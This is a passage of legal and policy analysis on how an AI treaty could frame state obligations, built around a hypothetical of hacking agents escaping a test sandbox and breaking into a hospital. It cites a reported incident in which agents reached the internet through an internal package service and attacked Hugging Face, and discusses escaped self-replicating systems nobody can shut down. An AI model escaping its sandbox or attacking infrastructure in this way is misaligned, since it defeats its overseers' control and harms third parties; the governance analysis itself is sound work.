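Article 25, on necessity, covers a state that deliberately breaks an obligation to avoid something worse. It would not excuse the hospital break-in, because State A did not choose to let the agents in. It might matter if State A crossed a red line on purpose. Suppose an escaped agent on servers in State C is shutting down State A's power grid, and State A sends its own AI agents to break into those servers and delete it. State A would have to show that this was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and that it did not seriously impair an essential interest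 of State C, of any other state to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.

In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground outside British territorial waters and leaked oil that threatened the English coast. After other measures failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. No other state protested, but Britain never offered a legal justification, so the episode is only limited evidence of what the law allows. In the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case, the International Court of Justice accepted necessity as part of customary law but rejected Hungary's use of it to excuse stopping work on the dams. It said that the excuse is exceptional and that the state relying on it is not the sole judge of whether the conditions are met.

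Earlier expert warnings could help State A prove the danger, which must be objectively established, not merely feared. But a state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation or if the obligation excludes the plea. If the agent attacking the grid had escaped from a laboratory in State A after officials ignored warnings about it, the plea would probably fail.

A government might also claim that it had to build a forbidden system because a rival was about to build one. It would need more than suspicion to establish an imminent peril, and it would have to show that no negotiation, inspection or countermeasure could have dealt with the danger.

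## How would a breach be proved, and what would follow?

Suppose State A has no excuse for the hospital break-in, and State B takes State A to a tribunal whose authority both have accepted, since an international court cannot hear a case against a state that has not consented. The treaty contains all three promises: no break-ins, reasonable care to prevent them, and an inspection of every sandbox before a test of hacking agents.

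The break-in cost the hospital $8 million. State A's inspector never visited the sandbox. Two weeks before the break-in, the developer's monitoring tool raised an alert, and the developer forwarded it to State A's regulator, where nobody opened it.

### State B's three claims

To prove a breach of the **obligation of result**, State B must show that agents entered the hospital's network and that they ran under State A's jurisdiction. State B can prove the entry with the hospital's logs. The agents' origin is harder to prove, because agents can work through stolen accounts and rented computers in other countries. After Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into, the public waited five days to learn whose agents were responsible.

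State B does not need to see the regulator's files to prove the breach. State A may respond that the agents were somebody else's, or that the hospital's network does not count as critical infrastructure. If both defenses fail, State A owes the $8 million, or less if the hospital's own negligence contributed, for example by leaving passwords exposed.

The claim about the **specified step** depends on one document, the inspection report. In *Armed Activities* (2022), a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, the International Court of Justice restated the rule that a party must normally prove the facts it alleges, but said judges can apply it flexibly when the other side is better placed to establish those facts. State A could easily produce a report if it had one, so State B should win a declaration that State A broke its promise to inspect. To recover the $8 million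 under this promise, State B would also have to show that the missed inspection caused the break-in.

To prove the due diligence claim, State B must show what a careful regulator would have done and how State A's regulator fell short. State A's laws are public, but its enforcement records and internal emails are not. The developer holds many of the other facts. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists what outsiders did not know about the Hugging Face attack in July: how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether similar incidents had come first, and how long detection took. OpenAI and METR have since answered several of these questions, but only because OpenAI chose to cooperate.

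Even the host state's officials may lack this information. California, New York and Illinois have laws that require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Arnold and Llerena concluded that the attack arguably did not qualify. Three of the four incident categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A report has to include little more than the date and a brief summary.

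The ICJ gives special weight to reliable evidence in which a state's own representatives acknowledge unfavorable facts. An internal memo in which officials admit that the regulator ignored alerts would therefore badly damage State A's case. A developer's public apology would help show what happened, but it would not be an admission by State A. The ICJ also does not presume that missing evidence would have helped the party that wanted it. A regulator that kept poor records could benefit from this, although a tribunal can still draw inferences from circumstantial evidence, as in the *Corfu Channel* case.

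### Would proper care have kept the agents out?

If State B proves carelessness, it still has to connect the carelessness to the damage. This is difficult when the carelessness was an omission, such as a failure to inspect. Investigators can trace what the agents did from one computer to the next, but they have to work out hypothetically whether an inspection would have stopped them.

Suppose an inspector would have had a 70% chance of noticing the flaw in the sandbox, the developer would then have had a 90% chance of fixing it properly, and after that there would have been an 80% chance that the agents found no other way out. Each step is likely, but the chance that the inspection would have protected the hospital is only 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 50%.

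The unopened alert is a much better basis for the claim. An official who read it could have ordered the developer to stop the test, which would have kept the agents from breaking into anything. An omission is easiest to connect to the damage when it comes late and has a simple remedy, like Albania's failure to warn the British ships. Careless legislation years earlier may be the more serious failing, but it is harder to connect to the damage.

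In its 2025 climate opinion, the ICJ explained that a state can breach an obligation without causing harm, but that a claimant seeking reparation must prove causation. This requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury, a test the Court considers flexible enough for complicated cases. The Court rejected some governments' argument that nobody could prove causation for a problem as diffuse as climate change, and others' argument that judges should presume it.

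The judges divided the question of causation for climate change into two parts. A claimant has to show that human emissions caused an event such as a flood, which science can often establish, and then how much of the damage can be attributed to a particular state. State B must similarly show that the agents caused the shutdown, and then that they got out because of State A's omission. Under an obligation of result, it only has to prove the first.

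The Court did not say how likely it must be that proper care would have prevented the damage. In the Bosnian Genocide case it had required sufficient certainty, and a 50% chance would almost certainly fail that test. State B has some room to argue for a lower standard, because the Court repeated in its climate opinion that the necessary connection may vary with the rule broken and the nature of the injury.

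State A could also argue that somebody else broke the chain of causation, for instance by giving the agents malicious instructions. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argues that attacks exploiting well-known weaknesses in AI systems are hard to call unforeseeable. He thinks only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the chain. He was writing about states that deploy AI themselves, but his reasoning also fits a regulator that ignored a known danger. A state is also not exempt from reparation merely because the harm had several causes.

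### What Uganda had to disprove

In one situation, the ICJ has relieved the claimant of having to prove causation. Ugandan troops fought in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 1998 to 2003 and occupied the district of Ituri. As the occupying power, Uganda had a duty of vigilance to prevent abuses there by others, including rebels acting on their own account. The Court found in 2005 that Uganda had failed in this duty.

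When the two countries could not agree on reparation, Uganda relied on the Bosnian Genocide judgment to argue that Congo had to show with sufficient certainty that proper vigilance would have prevented the damage. In 2022 the judges rejected the comparison because the earlier case had not involved an occupation. For injuries in occupied Ituri, Uganda had to prove that its failure had not caused them. Outside Ituri, Congo still had the burden of proof, and Uganda owed nothing for what rebel groups did there unless its own support was a sufficiently direct and certain cause.

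The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ’s Armed Activities Reparations Judgment* observes that the Court deduced a rule about proof from the nature of Uganda's obligation. State B could ask for the same treatment, since State A also has a duty of vigilance and the evidence is on territory that State A controls. This would solve most of State B's problem, but the argument will probably fail, because the Court tied the reversal of the burden of proof to occupation and held in *Corfu Channel* that control of territory does not by itself reverse the burden. Governments that want State A to disprove causation should say so in the treaty.

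Congo had claimed more than $11 billion. The Court awarded $325 million, less than 3% of that.

| Type of damage | Congo's claim | Award |
|---|---|---|
| To people | $4.35 billion | $225 million |
| To property | $240 million | $40 million |
| To natural resources | $1.04 billion | $60 million |
| To the economy as a whole | $5.71 billion | nothing |

Much of the evidence had disappeared, so the judges did not require Congo to identify every victim or destroyed building, and they accepted looser proof of the amount of damage than of responsibility for it. They used UN investigations and expert reports to establish a range of possibilities and set overall sums within it. Congo had claimed for 180,000 civilian deaths, but the judges put the number for which Uganda owed reparation at 10,000 to 15,000, according to The Phnom Penh Post's *UN court orders Uganda to pay DRC $325m war compensation*.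 Even if the whole $225 million had been for deaths, it would have come to $15,000 to $22,500 per death.

Congo's claim for damage to its whole economy failed on causation. The Court did not consider the method of Congo's economic model reliable enough for an award. A country that blamed an AI incident for a fall in its national income could expect the same difficulty.

The Court awards this kind of overall sum only exceptionally, when the evidence leaves no doubt that a wrongful act caused a proven injury and only the amount is uncertain. In State B's case, the hospital's invoices show what it lost, but nobody knows whether the missed inspection would have prevented the loss. State B therefore cannot rely on the *Armed Activities* judgment to claim $4 million for a 50% chance.

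### Cessation, assurances and reparation

After a breach, State A's first obligation is cessation, which means ending any wrongful conduct that is still going on. If the breach is a continuing lack of care, State A must fix its system of oversight. In the climate opinion, the ICJ added that a state may have to revoke laws and administrative decisions that are themselves wrongful. A tribunal could therefore tell State A to withdraw a license for a test that it should never have allowed. State A remains bound by the treaty even if it pays compensation.

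State B can also ask for assurances that the breach will not happen again, or for guarantees, which involve practical preventive measures. After repeated demonstrations against the American embassy in Moscow in 1964 and 1965, President Johnson insisted on proper protection and called regrets and compensation "no substitute" for it. In the *LaGrand* case, the ICJ accepted that an American commitment to carry out specific measures was a sufficient general assurance. A promise to employ someone to read alerts could be worth more to State B than the $8 million.

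Reparation is meant to wipe out the consequences of the breach as far as possible. It can involve restoring the earlier situation (restitution), paying for losses that restitution cannot repair (compensation), and measures such as an apology (satisfaction). State A's developer might help rebuild the hospital's systems, and State A would pay for the remaining losses. The ICJ usually treats its own declaration of a breach as enough satisfaction. It refused Congo's request for another $100 million as satisfaction, and it does not award punitive damages.

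States that suffered no harm may also be able to complain. When a treaty protects an interest common to all its parties, an unharmed party can demand that the breach stop, that it not be repeated, and that the victim receive reparation, but it can't claim compensation for itself. The ICJ applied this rule to the climate treaties because they protect something all states share. The same reasoning would apply fairly well to an AI red line against systems that escape human control. A ban on hospital break-ins looks more like a set of separate promises between pairs of states, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

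### Retaliation against a careful state

If State A refuses to comply, State B may take countermeasures. Host states have reason to worry about this under an obligation of result, because even if State A inspected every sandbox and read every alert, one malfunction would put it in breach and might expose it to countermeasures.

The limits on countermeasures make this less alarming. The International Law Commission's commentary, reprinted with later rulings in *Countermeasures*, says they are meant to end the breach and obtain reparation, not to punish. State B must first demand compliance, and it must offer to negotiate. It may not use force, and its measures must be proportionate and as reversible as possible. Considerations of humanity would prevent it from sending its own agents into a hospital in State A. It probably needs the World Trade Organization's authorization before suspending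 a trade concession it owes under that organization's rules.

A careful State A can therefore usually end the threat of countermeasures. Once the agents are gone and State A has paid the $8 million, State B has nothing left to obtain by them. If the two states disagree about the amount, State A can submit the dispute in good faith to a tribunal that can bind them both, and State B must then suspend its countermeasures. The danger is greater if no such tribunal exists, particularly for a small host state facing a powerful victim.

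It is also greater if one flaw releases agents into thirty countries at once. Every injured state could take measures proportionate to its own loss, and State A might face measures from all thirty on the same day. Careful inspection would reduce the chance of such a release but would not be a defense.

A due diligence obligation gives a careful State A better legal protection, because State A is not in breach, but it may not prevent retaliation. State B must decide how to respond before seeing the regulator's files, and it could honestly conclude that State A was careless. According to the Commission, a state that takes countermeasures "acts at its peril" if it is wrong about the breach. If a tribunal later found that State A had taken proper care, State B's suspension of the trade concession would have been unlawful. In the meantime, each government would believe the other had broken the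 law. They would have less to disagree about under an obligation of result.

The objection is therefore a good reason to avoid obligations of result in a treaty that has no binding way to settle disputes. It is weaker where a tribunal is available, and a treaty can also exclude countermeasures altogether. Under any version of the treaty, State B could still take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as ending voluntary aid, even if State A was careful.

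### What each rule rewards

States also choose rules for their effect on future behavior. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared two such rules for private accidents. Strict liability resembles the financial side of an obligation of result, while negligence, under which people pay only if they were careless, resembles due diligence. In his basic model, parties care only about expected costs, the legal system costs nothing to run, and courts can tell whether someone took proper care.

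Suppose that proper oversight costs State A 10 and reduces the expected harm to other states from 25 to 5. State A should provide it, because the total cost is 15 with oversight and 25 without. If courts worked perfectly, State A would choose to do so under either rule. Under a result rule, it would pay 15 with oversight and 25 without. Under a diligence rule, it would pay only the 10 for oversight if it provided it, and 25 otherwise.

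Now suppose that victims can trace only a share *t* of the harm to State A. Under a result rule, State A expects to pay 10 + 5t with care and 25t without it. Care is cheaper if:

10 + 5t < 25t, so 20t > 10 and t > 50%

Under a diligence rule, let *d* be the probability, when harm occurs, that a tribunal detects State A's carelessness and orders it to pay. State A expects to pay 10 with care and 25d without it. Care is cheaper if:

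10 < 25d, so d > 40%

The diligence rule has the lower threshold because State A escapes all liability by taking care, while under a result rule it still pays for some of the remaining harm. But a breach of the diligence rule is harder to detect, because the tribunal has to both trace the harm to State A and recognize the carelessness. If victims can trace 60% of harms, the result rule works. The diligence rule then works only if the tribunal also recognizes carelessness in more than two thirds of those cases, since 0.4 ÷ 0.6 is about 67%.

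The rules on causation can remove the advantage of the lower threshold. Even with proper care, 5 of the 25 units of harm would have occurred. If a tribunal subtracts them, a careless State A expects to pay 20d instead of 25d, and the threshold rises to 50%. A stricter tribunal might require 95% certainty that care would have prevented the incident. If care works by making incidents rarer, it would have prevented 20 of every 25, so the chance that it would have prevented any particular one is 80%. Without other evidence about the incident, the tribunal would never award compensation, and State A would have no financial reason to be careful.

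Shavell's main finding was about how much of a risky activity people engage in. Suppose State A gains 12 from a program of testing hacking agents. With proper care, the program costs 10 for oversight and causes 5 in expected harm abroad, so its total cost of 15 exceeds the gain. Under a diligence rule, State A goes ahead because it pays only the 10. Under a result rule with perfect tracing, it would have to pay the full 15, so it cancels the program.

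He also warned that injurers will tend to neglect anything outside the courts' standard of care, such as research into safety technology. If tribunals ask only whether State A required a standard sandbox, a diligence rule gives State A little reason to pay for research into a better one.

These points favor a result rule for tests of hacking agents. Shavell suggested that strict liability suits activities that stand out and impose a real risk on people going about ordinary business, such as keeping wild animals. Testing hacking agents stands out against ordinary activities like running a hospital, though the hospital can also protect itself by updating its software. *Liability for accidents* (The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, 2008) explains that negligence rules lead people to take the best level of care if courts set the standard correctly, as does strict liability with a defense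 that the victim was negligent. Setting the standard correctly is hard for AI oversight, which still lacks agreed standards.

### Where governments differ from firms

The injurers in Shavell's model bear the costs of their own decisions, but a government pays with taxpayers' money, often long after the responsible officials have left. Uganda's war in Congo began in 1998, and the last of its five $65 million reparations installments fell due in September 2026. A minister deciding whether to hire more AI inspectors is unlikely to give much weight to a judgment twenty years away.

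Money may also matter less to states than a finding that one of them broke the law. A commentator named Kambale, quoted in *The ups and downs of a historic ruling on reparations*, said that Congo went to the ICJ primarily to get a declaration that Uganda had acted unlawfully. How much such a declaration hurts a government can depend on how much that government values its reputation. The effect is hard to include in a model because it does not rise in proportion to the harm.

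National courts can sometimes make up for poor detection by raising damages. If victims could trace only 40% of harms, a court could multiply each award by 2.5 so that the injurer paid the full amount on average. The ICJ does not award punitive damages, so it could not do this unless a treaty allowed it. If State A has not consented to any tribunal, its expected payment may be close to zero under both rules.

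Governments also do not run the private tests they regulate. State A can pass the cost of liability on to the developer through license fees or compulsory insurance, which will give the developer a reason to be careful. If State A doesn't, taxpayers will bear the cost of risks that the developer controls. A laboratory can also bring a country prestige and military advantage, so its government might accept a program even when the expected claims exceed the program's profits.

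### Hidden incidents and paper compliance

A government that must pay for every incident has a reason to hide incidents, while one that must pay only for carelessness has a reason to look careful. Suppose, for example, that victims normally trace 60% of the harm, and a tribunal recognizes carelessness in 80% of those cases. State A can spend 1 on hiding incidents, so that victims trace only 20% of the harm. It could instead spend the same amount on impressive rules and reports that change nothing in the laboratories but reduce the tribunal's chance of recognizing carelessness from 80% to 20%.

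| What State A does | Expected cost under a result rule | Expected cost under a diligence rule |
|---|---|---|
| Takes real care | 13 | 10 |
| Takes no care | 15 | 12 |
| Takes real care and hides incidents | 12 | 11 |
| Takes no care and hides incidents | 6 | 5 |
| Takes no care but produces good paperwork | 16 | 4 |

A careless government gains from concealing an incident under both rules, but a careful government gains only under the result rule, where concealment lowers its expected cost from 13 to 12. This is a serious disadvantage of the result rule, because other governments could learn most from incidents that happened despite good precautions. OpenAI publicly identified its agents as the Hugging Face attackers within a day of connecting the two events. If the United States had owed compensation for every such break-in, its officials would have had a reason to discourage that statement.

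A government can hide less when an incident has victims, because a hospital that has lost its computers will know that something happened. But victims may not know who was responsible, and some intrusions cause no visible damage. A government can make incidents harder to conceal by protecting employees who report them and giving outside investigators access to developers' records, though it has less reason to do so if it has to pay compensation every time an incident is reported.

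Producing paperwork is the easiest way for a state to appear compliant under a diligence rule, though it would not excuse a failure under a result rule. The ICJ tries to prevent this by requiring vigilance in enforcement as well as suitable laws, but judges can read an inspection report more easily than they can tell whether the inspector understood the sandbox. A duty to take a specified step, such as inspecting a laboratory, has the same weakness, because a ten-minute visit may satisfy it unless the treaty sets out what an inspection involves.

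Careful inspection can even make a government's legal position worse. Arnold and Llerena warn that if developers must report only what their risk assessments reveal, and no rule sets minimum standards for those assessments, developers have an incentive to do them badly or not at all. State A's regulator could have a similar incentive to check only the developer's paperwork and report that everything was in order, because if an inspector finds a flaw, State B can later use State A's knowledge of it against State A.

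## Which red lines can carry which obligation, and how could a treaty say so?

Negotiators can choose the kind of obligation separately for each AI red line. Arms control and space treaties suggest that states accept an obligation of result when a government can stop the forbidden act beforehand and other governments can tell whether it happened. Proposed AI red lines differ widely on both points and fall into four groups: decisions that a state makes itself, large training runs, misuse by private people, and things that AI systems do without being asked.

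### Who can stop the forbidden act?

An obligation of result fits **a state's own decisions**. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a human, not an AI system, must control the decision to use a nuclear weapon, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*. A government can keep this promise by not building the system it has ruled out. A promise to make reasonable efforts would be strange, because a government has no difficulty keeping its own launch authority.

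Due diligence would be even harder to check than a strict obligation, because an inspector would have to judge the care behind a nuclear command system as well as the system itself. The fact that no foreign inspector will get to examine such a system is therefore no reason to prefer due diligence. Defining human control is a bigger problem. If an officer has thirty seconds to approve a computer's recommendation, governments could disagree about whether a human controls the decision, and even a strict obligation requires little of them if the treaty defines control loosely.

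Many of the uses that human rights groups want to ban also belong here. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) lists biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing, and systems designed to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. A state can promise that its own ministries and police forces will not do these things, but it has to stop companies from doing them, so the same red line needs a second, weaker obligation covering private users.

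**Large training runs** are the next best candidates for an obligation of result. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialized chips, and officials can license a data center much as they license a rocket launch. China Focus counts only about two dozen frontier laboratories in the United States and China together. It is difficult to decide how large a run has to be before a government can be expected to notice it.

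Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, provide figures that help to answer this. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organization, and their draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. They estimate that 16 H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia, would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations. If speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, then:

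days needed = 7.3 × (16 ÷ number of chips) × (operations ÷ 10^22)

The last column of the table gives their view of how easily authorities could find a cluster of each size.

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations | Can authorities find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
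| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |

A developer who wanted to finish a run of 10^26 operations within a year would need several thousand chips. State A could probably detect that many, so it could reasonably promise that no such run would take place without permission. A run of 10^24 operations takes only twelve days on 1,000 chips, and State A might miss it even if it searched hard.

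Scher and colleagues chose the lower limit for safety, because better algorithms keep making models more capable for the same number of operations. The limit that a government can most easily guarantee may therefore be too high to prevent the danger. A treaty could impose an obligation of result above the higher limit and an obligation of due diligence between the two. The host state should be able to find smaller clusters than foreign intelligence services can, because it can require owners to report their chips and can examine sales records. But as chips become more efficient, they will become easier to hide, so negotiators would have to revise the limits.

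**Private misuse** is much harder for a state to guarantee against. If someone at home uses a downloaded model to write malicious software, State A can punish the person but probably could not have known in advance. The chemical weapons treaty offers a workable pattern, in which each state takes the specified step of passing a criminal law and then takes reasonable care to enforce it. State A can ask more of a developer that keeps its model's weights and is able to close a customer's account.

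The most difficult group is **unprompted system behavior**, such as break-ins and self-replication. A developer chooses whether to run a test, on which machines and with what connections, but not what the agents then do. The host state has even less control. Since nobody can yet show that such failures are rare enough, a state cannot realistically guarantee how private systems will behave.

A state can guarantee more about the human decisions that precede a break-in. A treaty could forbid anyone to test hacking agents on machines with a route to the public internet. An inspector can check the network connection before a test begins, so a state that licenses every test could accept an obligation of result for this rule. For the break-in itself, due diligence fits better, together with specified steps and duties to respond quickly. If a government runs the agents itself, as Britain's AI Security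 Institute did in July, it should promise a result, because its own staff can shut the agents down.

Global Partners Digital reserves the term "red line" for harms inherent in a system's purpose, which no safeguard can remove. It separates these from harms that better design or oversight can reduce. An escape is usually a harm of the second kind, so the organization would probably not call a rule against escapes a red line. People who all support "AI red lines" can therefore be asking governments for quite different promises.

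### What if one failure is too many?

This sorting gives the weakest guarantee to a group that includes what may be the worst outcome, a system that copies itself and that nobody can shut down. Scher and colleagues write that the creation of superintelligence, by which they mean AI able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction, "cannot be allowed to happen even once". Under a due diligence obligation, a state that took every proper precaution would not be in breach if the system escaped anyway. That might be acceptable when a hospital loses two days' work, but it seems absurd for the end of the world, where no compensation is possible and only prevention matters.

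The objection is right about the stakes, but an obligation of result gives little protection. A state breaches it only when the prohibited event happens, and if that event is irreversible, State B's legal claim arises too late to be useful. State B needs grounds to complain while the system is still in training, and a limit on training or a duty to inspect would provide them.

The threat of liability is also a weak deterrent here. State A cannot pay more than it has, however large the catastrophe. Its own people would be among the victims, and if that did not deter its government, a lawsuit would be very unlikely to.

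Due diligence also becomes stricter as the danger grows, and if the danger is grave enough, reasonable care can require a state to forbid the activity. State A would find it very hard to defend a license to train a system that its own experts thought nobody could shut down.

However, the standard also depends on other factors, which can lower it. *Due Diligence in International Law* (Besson, 2023) lists the state's knowledge of the risk, its capacity to act and its control over the source. A government that knew little about the worst danger and had little control over it might owe less care to prevent it than to prevent a familiar one. Supporters of strict obligations can fairly say that nobody should weigh such factors when everyone's life is at stake.

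The best way to meet their concern is to place the obligation of result earlier, on chips and training runs that officials can see. Scher and colleagues largely do this. Their opening article forbids superintelligence in sweeping terms, but most of the later articles cover counting chips, capping training runs and letting inspectors in. This approach would fail if somebody could build a dangerous system on a small hidden cluster. But an obligation of result for the final outcome would fail too, because no government could keep it and it would only determine whom to blame.

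The objection remains strong for near misses. If agents escape and copy themselves to a few servers before being caught, an obligation of result would make that a breach at once, without months of argument about who had been careful, and would put pressure on State A to fix the problem before the next escape. A due diligence clause on its own lacks these advantages, but a treaty can recover much of them by presuming carelessness after an escape and setting deadlines for the response.

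### The seabed mining model

The law of the sea already makes states answer for private companies in a risky business without requiring them to guarantee how the companies behave. A company may mine the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction only if it has a contract with the International Seabed Authority and a state sponsors it. Nauru, a small Pacific island state that sponsored a mining company, feared that an accident could cost far more than it could afford. In May 2010 the Authority's council asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), what obligations sponsoring states had.

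ITLOS's unanimous February 2011 opinion, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area*, divided a sponsor's obligations into two kinds.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a sponsoring state "to ensure" that the company it sponsors follows the rules. The judges read this as an obligation of conduct, although the wording suggests one of result. The state must make its best possible efforts, but it is not in breach every time the company breaks the rules. The judges explained that treaties often use "ensure" as a compromise, because it would be unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by a private company and unsatisfactory to let it avoid responsibility on the ground that private acts are not its own. The French and Spanish versions support the judges' reading, since their verbs are closer to "watch over".

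A sponsoring state also has "direct obligations" that apply whatever the company does. These include helping the Authority supervise mining, taking precautions, following best environmental practices, and ensuring that victims can claim compensation in its courts. Some resemble specified steps, but others are almost as open-ended as due diligence, such as the obligation to take precautions. Meeting these obligations counts as evidence that the state was diligent.

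If the company causes damage, the sponsoring state is not liable as long as it took "all necessary and appropriate measures" to make the company comply. This exemption does not cover a state that breached its direct obligations. The measures must include laws, regulations and administrative action. A contract between the state and the company is not enough, and the judges noted that outsiders might never see such a contract and could not rely on it against the state.

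Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. These specific, dated steps may do a lot of good. But under a treaty modeled on the seabed rules, the United States could not rely on the companies' agreement alone. It would also need laws, and officials to enforce them.

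Three other parts of the opinion would be useful for AI:

- The judges thought that looking for minerals generally needed less care than exploring a deposit, and exploring less than extracting. A treaty could likewise ask for more care over a test of hacking agents than over a chatbot that answers questions about train times.
- States must keep their measures under review, because precautions that were once good enough can become outdated.
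- The duty to ensure compliance is the same for rich and poor states. Otherwise companies could look for lenient sponsors "of convenience", as AI developers might look for lenient places to put data centers. The judges did allow the duty of precaution to vary with a state's capabilities.

The judges acknowledged that the model leaves some victims unpaid. This can happen when the sponsor has taken every required measure but the company causes more damage than it can pay for, or when the sponsor was careless but nobody can show that its carelessness caused the damage. Some governments argued that the sponsor should cover the shortfall. The judges ruled this out, along with strict liability, and found no rule of customary law that filled the gap. They suggested that the Authority consider setting up a trust fund.

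Suppose State A had done everything properly, and the developer went bankrupt after paying $3 million of the hospital's $8 million. Under the seabed rules, nobody would owe the other $5 million. An AI treaty should set up a fund from the start, perhaps paid for by license fees, rather than only suggest one. The fund would also give State B some of what it wants from an obligation of result, without a finding that a careful State A broke the law.

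The opinion is advisory and concerns mining, but French (2011), in *From the Depths*, considered it relevant to international environmental law more widely, and the International Court of Justice drew on it in 2025. The harder problem in applying it to AI is that AI has no equivalent of the Seabed Authority, whose detailed rules set out what a sponsor has to make the company obey. Until a treaty or a technical agency supplies such rules, a duty to "ensure compliance" would leave open what the developer had to comply with.

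### Wording in the current proposals

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is strict in tone, but its verbs suggest several kinds of obligation. Each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its jurisdiction. Prohibiting development is a specific step that a state must take. Preventing it looks like an obligation of result, but in the Bosnian Genocide case the International Court of Justice read a duty "to prevent" as an obligation of conduct, and State A would argue for the same reading here.

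The chip rules have a similar ambiguity. Each party "ensures" that every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s is in a facility it has declared to the treaty's technical body. For smaller numbers of chips, parties only have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and to detect anyone assembling a larger cluster. A court that followed the 2011 opinion might hold that "ensures" also requires only reasonable efforts. State B would reply that two different phrases in neighboring paragraphs must mean different things.

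State B has the better argument on the wording, but that argument could put a state in breach over equipment that its police had honestly searched for. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would fit in a small server room, and Scher and colleagues accept that clusters of under 100 chips may be difficult to find. A treaty can avoid the dispute by adding a sentence on whether care is a defense.

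The specified steps in the draft are much clearer. They include:

- finding and listing all large clusters within 120 days, and updating the list at least every 90 days
- setting up a national agency that can punish people for forbidden research
- letting inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours of a demand
- acknowledging another party's complaint within 36 hours and explaining within five days

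Two further provisions deal with uncertainty. Under the draft, a training run that exceeds the limits without authorization "shall be assumed" to be aimed at superintelligence. An accuser therefore does not have to prove what the developer intended, and the text mentions no way for the developer to prove otherwise. The other provision requires the owner of a set of chips to power them off if the technical body decides that it cannot adequately verify what the chips are doing. This is a clever rule because the host state immediately loses the use of the chips when evidence is missing, without a lawsuit.

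The draft's enforcement provisions are less convincing. Inspecting a suspected site requires the consent of every member of an executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. A party that discovers a forbidden run must report and halt it, but the draft sets no deadline for doing so.

The draft also allows "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including military strikes on AI hardware. These require credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty's limits, whether or not the host state was careless. Even a government that had supervised its developers well could face a strike because of one hidden laboratory, so due diligence would protect it least in the most serious cases. The draft justifies such strikes as self-defense, but the UN Charter's rule refers to cases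 where an armed attack occurs, and many governments would reject the comparison between such an attack and building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

Legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly start from a less demanding idea of what states can promise. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) adds that governments can constrain how developers build and release frontier models in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. Obligations to take specified steps suit that approach best, because an auditor can confirm that a test had a license or that a sandbox had no internet connection, but cannot certify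 that an agent will never misbehave.

Verifying compliance across borders is still difficult. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, consider what the two countries could verify together and the limits of doing so. They expect verification to make each side more confident that the other is keeping its commitments. The choice of obligation affects how much inspectors have to see, because a state can more easily share the date of an inspection with a rival than the internal records that would show whether the inspection was done well.

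### Five versions of one clause

The differences are easiest to see in treaty language. Here are five ways to write a red line against AI systems breaking into critical infrastructure:

1. **Result:** "No AI system under a party's jurisdiction or control shall enter critical infrastructure in another party without permission. If one does, the host state is in breach, whatever care it took."
2. **Due diligence:** "Each party shall take all reasonable measures to prevent AI systems under its jurisdiction or control from entering critical infrastructure in another party without permission."
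3. **Specified steps:** "Before any test of AI agents' hacking abilities, the host state shall inspect the test environment, confirm that it has no direct or indirect route to the public internet, and appoint an official to read the developer's alerts every day."
4. **Rebuttable presumption:** "If an AI system enters critical infrastructure in another party without permission, a tribunal shall presume that the host state failed to take reasonable measures and that this failure caused the damage, unless the host state proves otherwise."
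5. **Deadline:** "Within 24 hours of receiving a report that an AI system has left the environment in which its operator authorized it to run, the host state shall halt all related runs in its jurisdiction. Within 36 hours of receiving the report, it shall notify all other parties."

Assume the same facts as before, and that the alert nobody opened reported that agents had left the sandbox.

The result clause would have required State A to keep the agents out by any means it chose, including a ban on such tests. It has no provisions on alerts or inspections, so it would give a regulator no instructions. Without the clause's second sentence, State A might argue that the treaty required only its best efforts.

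Under the due diligence clause, State A would have had to regulate such tests, enforce its rules and act on warnings. It very probably failed, given the unopened alert, but State B would have to prove both the failure and its effect.

With the specified steps, State A's officials would have known exactly what to do the day before the test. The word "indirect" matters because in July OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. An inspector who checked only for an open connection might have approved that sandbox.

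Any such list will go out of date. Scher and colleagues let the head of their technical body change certain limits immediately in an emergency, and those changes can last up to thirty days without the executive council's approval. A similar rule would let inspectors respond to a newly discovered escape route without waiting for a treaty conference.

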